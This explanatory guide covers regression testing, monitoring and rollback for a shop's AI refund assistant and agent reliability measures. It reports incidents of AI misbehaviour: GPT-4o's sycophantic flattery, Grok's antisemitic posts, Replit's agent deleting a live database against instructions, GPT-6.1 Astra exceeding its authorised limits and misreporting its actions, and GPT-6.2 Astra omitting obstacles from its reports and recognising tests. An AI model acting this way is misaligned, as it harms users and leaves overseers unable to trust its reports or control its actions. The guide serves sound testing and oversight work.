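After launch, the shop should run the same test set before and after every change to the model, system prompt, settings or tools. Software engineers call this regression testing. The order database is one of the assistant's tools, so a new date format there also counts as a change. If the database starts to write 3 April as 03/04, the assistant may read it as 4 March and refuse a valid refund.

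Such a comparison is meaningful only if the shop knows which model it is using. Where it can, it should ask its vendor for an exact version instead of a name that may later refer to a newer model. A model can change a lot under the same product name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), GPT-4o had five major updates in ChatGPT in less than a year, all aimed at its personality and helpfulness. Using a fixed version postpones the problem only until the vendor retires that version.

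An unchanged system prompt can also have a different effect on a new model. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, in Search Engine Journal, reports that OpenAI advises developers moving to this model to reconsider instructions such as "be concise", because its replies are already shorter by default. GPT-6 Astra tended to give detailed, formatted replies, so a shop might have used such an instruction to keep them below 120 words. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the same instruction might make the assistant leave out the return address. The new model may also propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, which could raise the share of "ask" decisions.

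The shop should compare the two versions message by message. Suppose 20 of 300 decisions differ, with 15 changing from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so the new version is probably worse, even though its accuracy fell by only 3.3 points. The shop can run the old version twice to find out how many decisions change by chance. An employee should then read the 15 new errors, since they may have a common cause, such as the word "gift".

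A prepared test set will miss some things that customers write, so the shop can also run last month's real messages through both versions without sending the replies to anyone. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar but much larger test. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model.

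### A training change: GPT-4o

Test results can also look good because the tests measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update changed the model's weights. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

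OpenAI had many of the right safeguards. Its prepared tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' response. Its published Model Spec had a rule against sycophancy, but none of its pre-deployment tests tracked it.

The trial with users could hardly have filled that gap. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage. The same kind of rating had helped train the model, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial. The shop would make the same mistake if it judged its assistant by customer satisfaction, because customers would be happy with an assistant that approved every refund.

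OpenAI finished rolling out a model update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that there was a problem with the model's behaviour. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

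### A change of instructions: Grok

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI wrote in a statement, reproduced on the website *Groks instructies*, that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced the problem to a code update on July 7 that brought back old instructions. The instructions changed how Grok interpreted users' posts and made it susceptible to the extremist views in some of them. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code and promised to publish the new system prompt.

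If this account is right, a few lines of text added by a program changed how the model behaved in public, without any retraining.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a change that xAI made to Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend, which told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek also thinks Grok's training probably played a role. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* calls xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse and notes how little the company has disclosed about Grok's training data. These explanations could both be true, since new instructions can trigger a behaviour while training determines how far the model takes it. Outsiders can't separate the two effects without running the same model under both the old and new instructions.

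xAI had already had a warning. According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*, it responded to an earlier incident with measures to stop employees changing the system prompt without permission. That kind of control doesn't help much if a code update can insert instructions by another route. The shop should therefore save and test the complete prompt that reaches the model, rather than the file in which its employees write the instructions.

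### Finding out which change did it

The shop can separate the effect of a new model from that of a new system prompt by testing all four combinations. Suppose it gets these shares of right decisions on 300 messages:

| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 96% | 90% |
| New model | 91% | 97% |

The new system prompt improves the new model's results but worsens the old model's. A shop that switched both and later reverted only the model would end up with 90%, the worst result in the table. It should save the model version, system prompt, tools and settings together, and restore all of them if it has to go back.

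If the new model did badly with either prompt, the shop would have a problem like OpenAI's. Extra instructions might reduce the harm for a while, but the shop would need another model to fix it. If both models did badly only with the new prompt, deleting the lines added to that prompt should be enough.

### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

A staged release gives the new version to a few customers first. The fewer messages that version handles, the more likely the release is to miss rare failures. If the shop receives 400 messages a day and sends 5% of them to the new version, it will take 15 days to collect 300 replies. It needs roughly that many for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that affects 1% of messages. Somebody also has to read the replies to recognise the failure.

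The shop should have an employee check a random sample of the assistant's refund decisions against the order records every week. Complaints are a poor substitute for these checks, because customers who are wrongly refused a refund may complain, but those who wrongly receive one almost certainly won't. The shop can also count how often the assistant answers "yes", "no" and "ask". A jump in "yes" from 70% to 80% on the day of a release would be a good reason to investigate.

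The shop should rerun its original test set from time to time, even if it has changed nothing itself, because a vendor may have made changes without telling it. OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra by adding automatic monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use the model with tools, which it says takes significant compute.

The shop should also write down the conditions for a rollback and the name of the person who can order one at night. For example, it might roll back after a single excessive refund, or if more than 5% of a week's sampled decisions are wrong. It also needs to rehearse the rollback. Restoring the old version won't recover money the assistant has already paid out, so the shop has to record which version handled each customer.

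Switching model versions during a conversation needs particular care. According to Search Engine Journal, from GPT-6.2 onwards OpenAI's service discards the model's earlier reasoning if the operator switches to a lower version. The older model would have to continue without it.

### Long conversations

A customer who gets a "no" will often write back, and after ten messages the prompt contains a long argument. The shop should count the whole conversation as one trial, because the replies share a history and an early mistake can lead to later ones.

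Replaying old conversations doesn't work well as a test, because the customer's second message answered the old assistant's first reply and may make no sense after a different one. The shop can instead have another language model play the customer, with fixed facts and a fixed aim. The simulated customer adds variation, so each scenario needs several runs.

Some useful tests are simple:

- Ask the same refund question in the first message and again in a separate conversation after ten messages about something else. The decision should be the same.
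- Have a customer who is too late insist five times without giving a new reason. The answer should remain "no".
- Have the same customer then mention that she misread the date on her receipt and bought the headphones 12 days ago. The assistant should look up the order again instead of repeating its "no".

Operators often shorten long conversations to save money, which can remove important details such as the purchase date. From GPT-6.2 onwards, editing earlier messages also makes OpenAI's service discard the model's earlier reasoning. The shop should test with conversations shortened the same way as its customers'. If its assistant keeps information about people between conversations, some test customers should have a history too. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad increase.

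### Agents that take many steps

An agent is a model that uses tools to do a task in several steps. Suppose the shop lets its assistant look up the order, check the policy, make the decision, pay the refund and email the customer. If each of the five steps goes right 98% of the time and any error ruins the task, the task succeeds about 90% of the time. With 50 such steps, it would succeed 36% of the time. Real agents can do better if they notice and correct their errors, or worse if one misreading spoils everything that follows.

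*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures, in four groups, for assessing reliability separately from the success rate. It borrows ideas from aviation and nuclear power.

| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost the same |
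| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool failures, new data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The measure of consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of

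(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With only a few runs the score comes out too high. Over the five runs per task that Rabanser and colleagues used, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, where they could change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks, in which earlier work had found errors. Besides the five ordinary runs, they tried five paraphrases of each task, changed the data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of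 20%.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often solved it on some runs and failed on others. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to approach a task.

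Most agents still performed well when tools broke or data formats changed. Rewording the instructions hurt performance more, and the size of the effect varied substantially between models, though the newest ones generally did somewhat better. Newer models' stated confidence also matched their actual success rate more closely. But on GAIA, recent models were no better than older ones at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and some were worse. An operator that planned to send low-confidence cases to an employee would have to check that the model's wrong decisions do get lower confidence.

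Recent models also broke the rules less often. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The overall score needs careful interpretation. The measure for rewording divides the average success rate on paraphrases by the rate on the original instructions, so gains on some tasks can hide losses on others. The combined score for confidence also rises with accuracy, even when agents' confidence matches their accuracy. An agent that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence gets 0.75, while one that is right 99% of the time and always reports 99% gets 0.99. The total also depends on the sequence of actions, though the shop may not care whether its agent reads the policy before or after the order. The results cover only 26 τ-bench tasks and one way of connecting each model to its tools, so they are better evidence of a general pattern than of which model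 to buy.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. By their formula, an agent that causes the most serious kind of harm in 1% of tasks still scores 0.99 for safety. They suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before putting an agent into production, and stricter levels when no person reviews its work. For example, an agent that handles a shop's refunds and fails unpredictably on one in ten may be useful if an employee checks each refund, but it shouldn't pay refunds alone.

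Written instructions are not enough to contain an agent. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The shop should limit what its agent can do, for example by giving it access to only one customer's order at a time, and require approval before any large payment.

A model can improve in other respects and still fail on this point. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its actions (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, so OpenAI had to choose between that persistence and a model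 that stayed within its limits.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the documents the model produces follow the user's directions more closely. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. An operator should therefore check the order and payment records to see what such an agent did, rather than rely on the agent's summary.

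GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that can tell a test from real work may behave better in the test, so a perfect score on 300 trials is weaker evidence than the arithmetic implies. The shop can make its test orders look like real ones, but will still have to check what the agent does with real customers.
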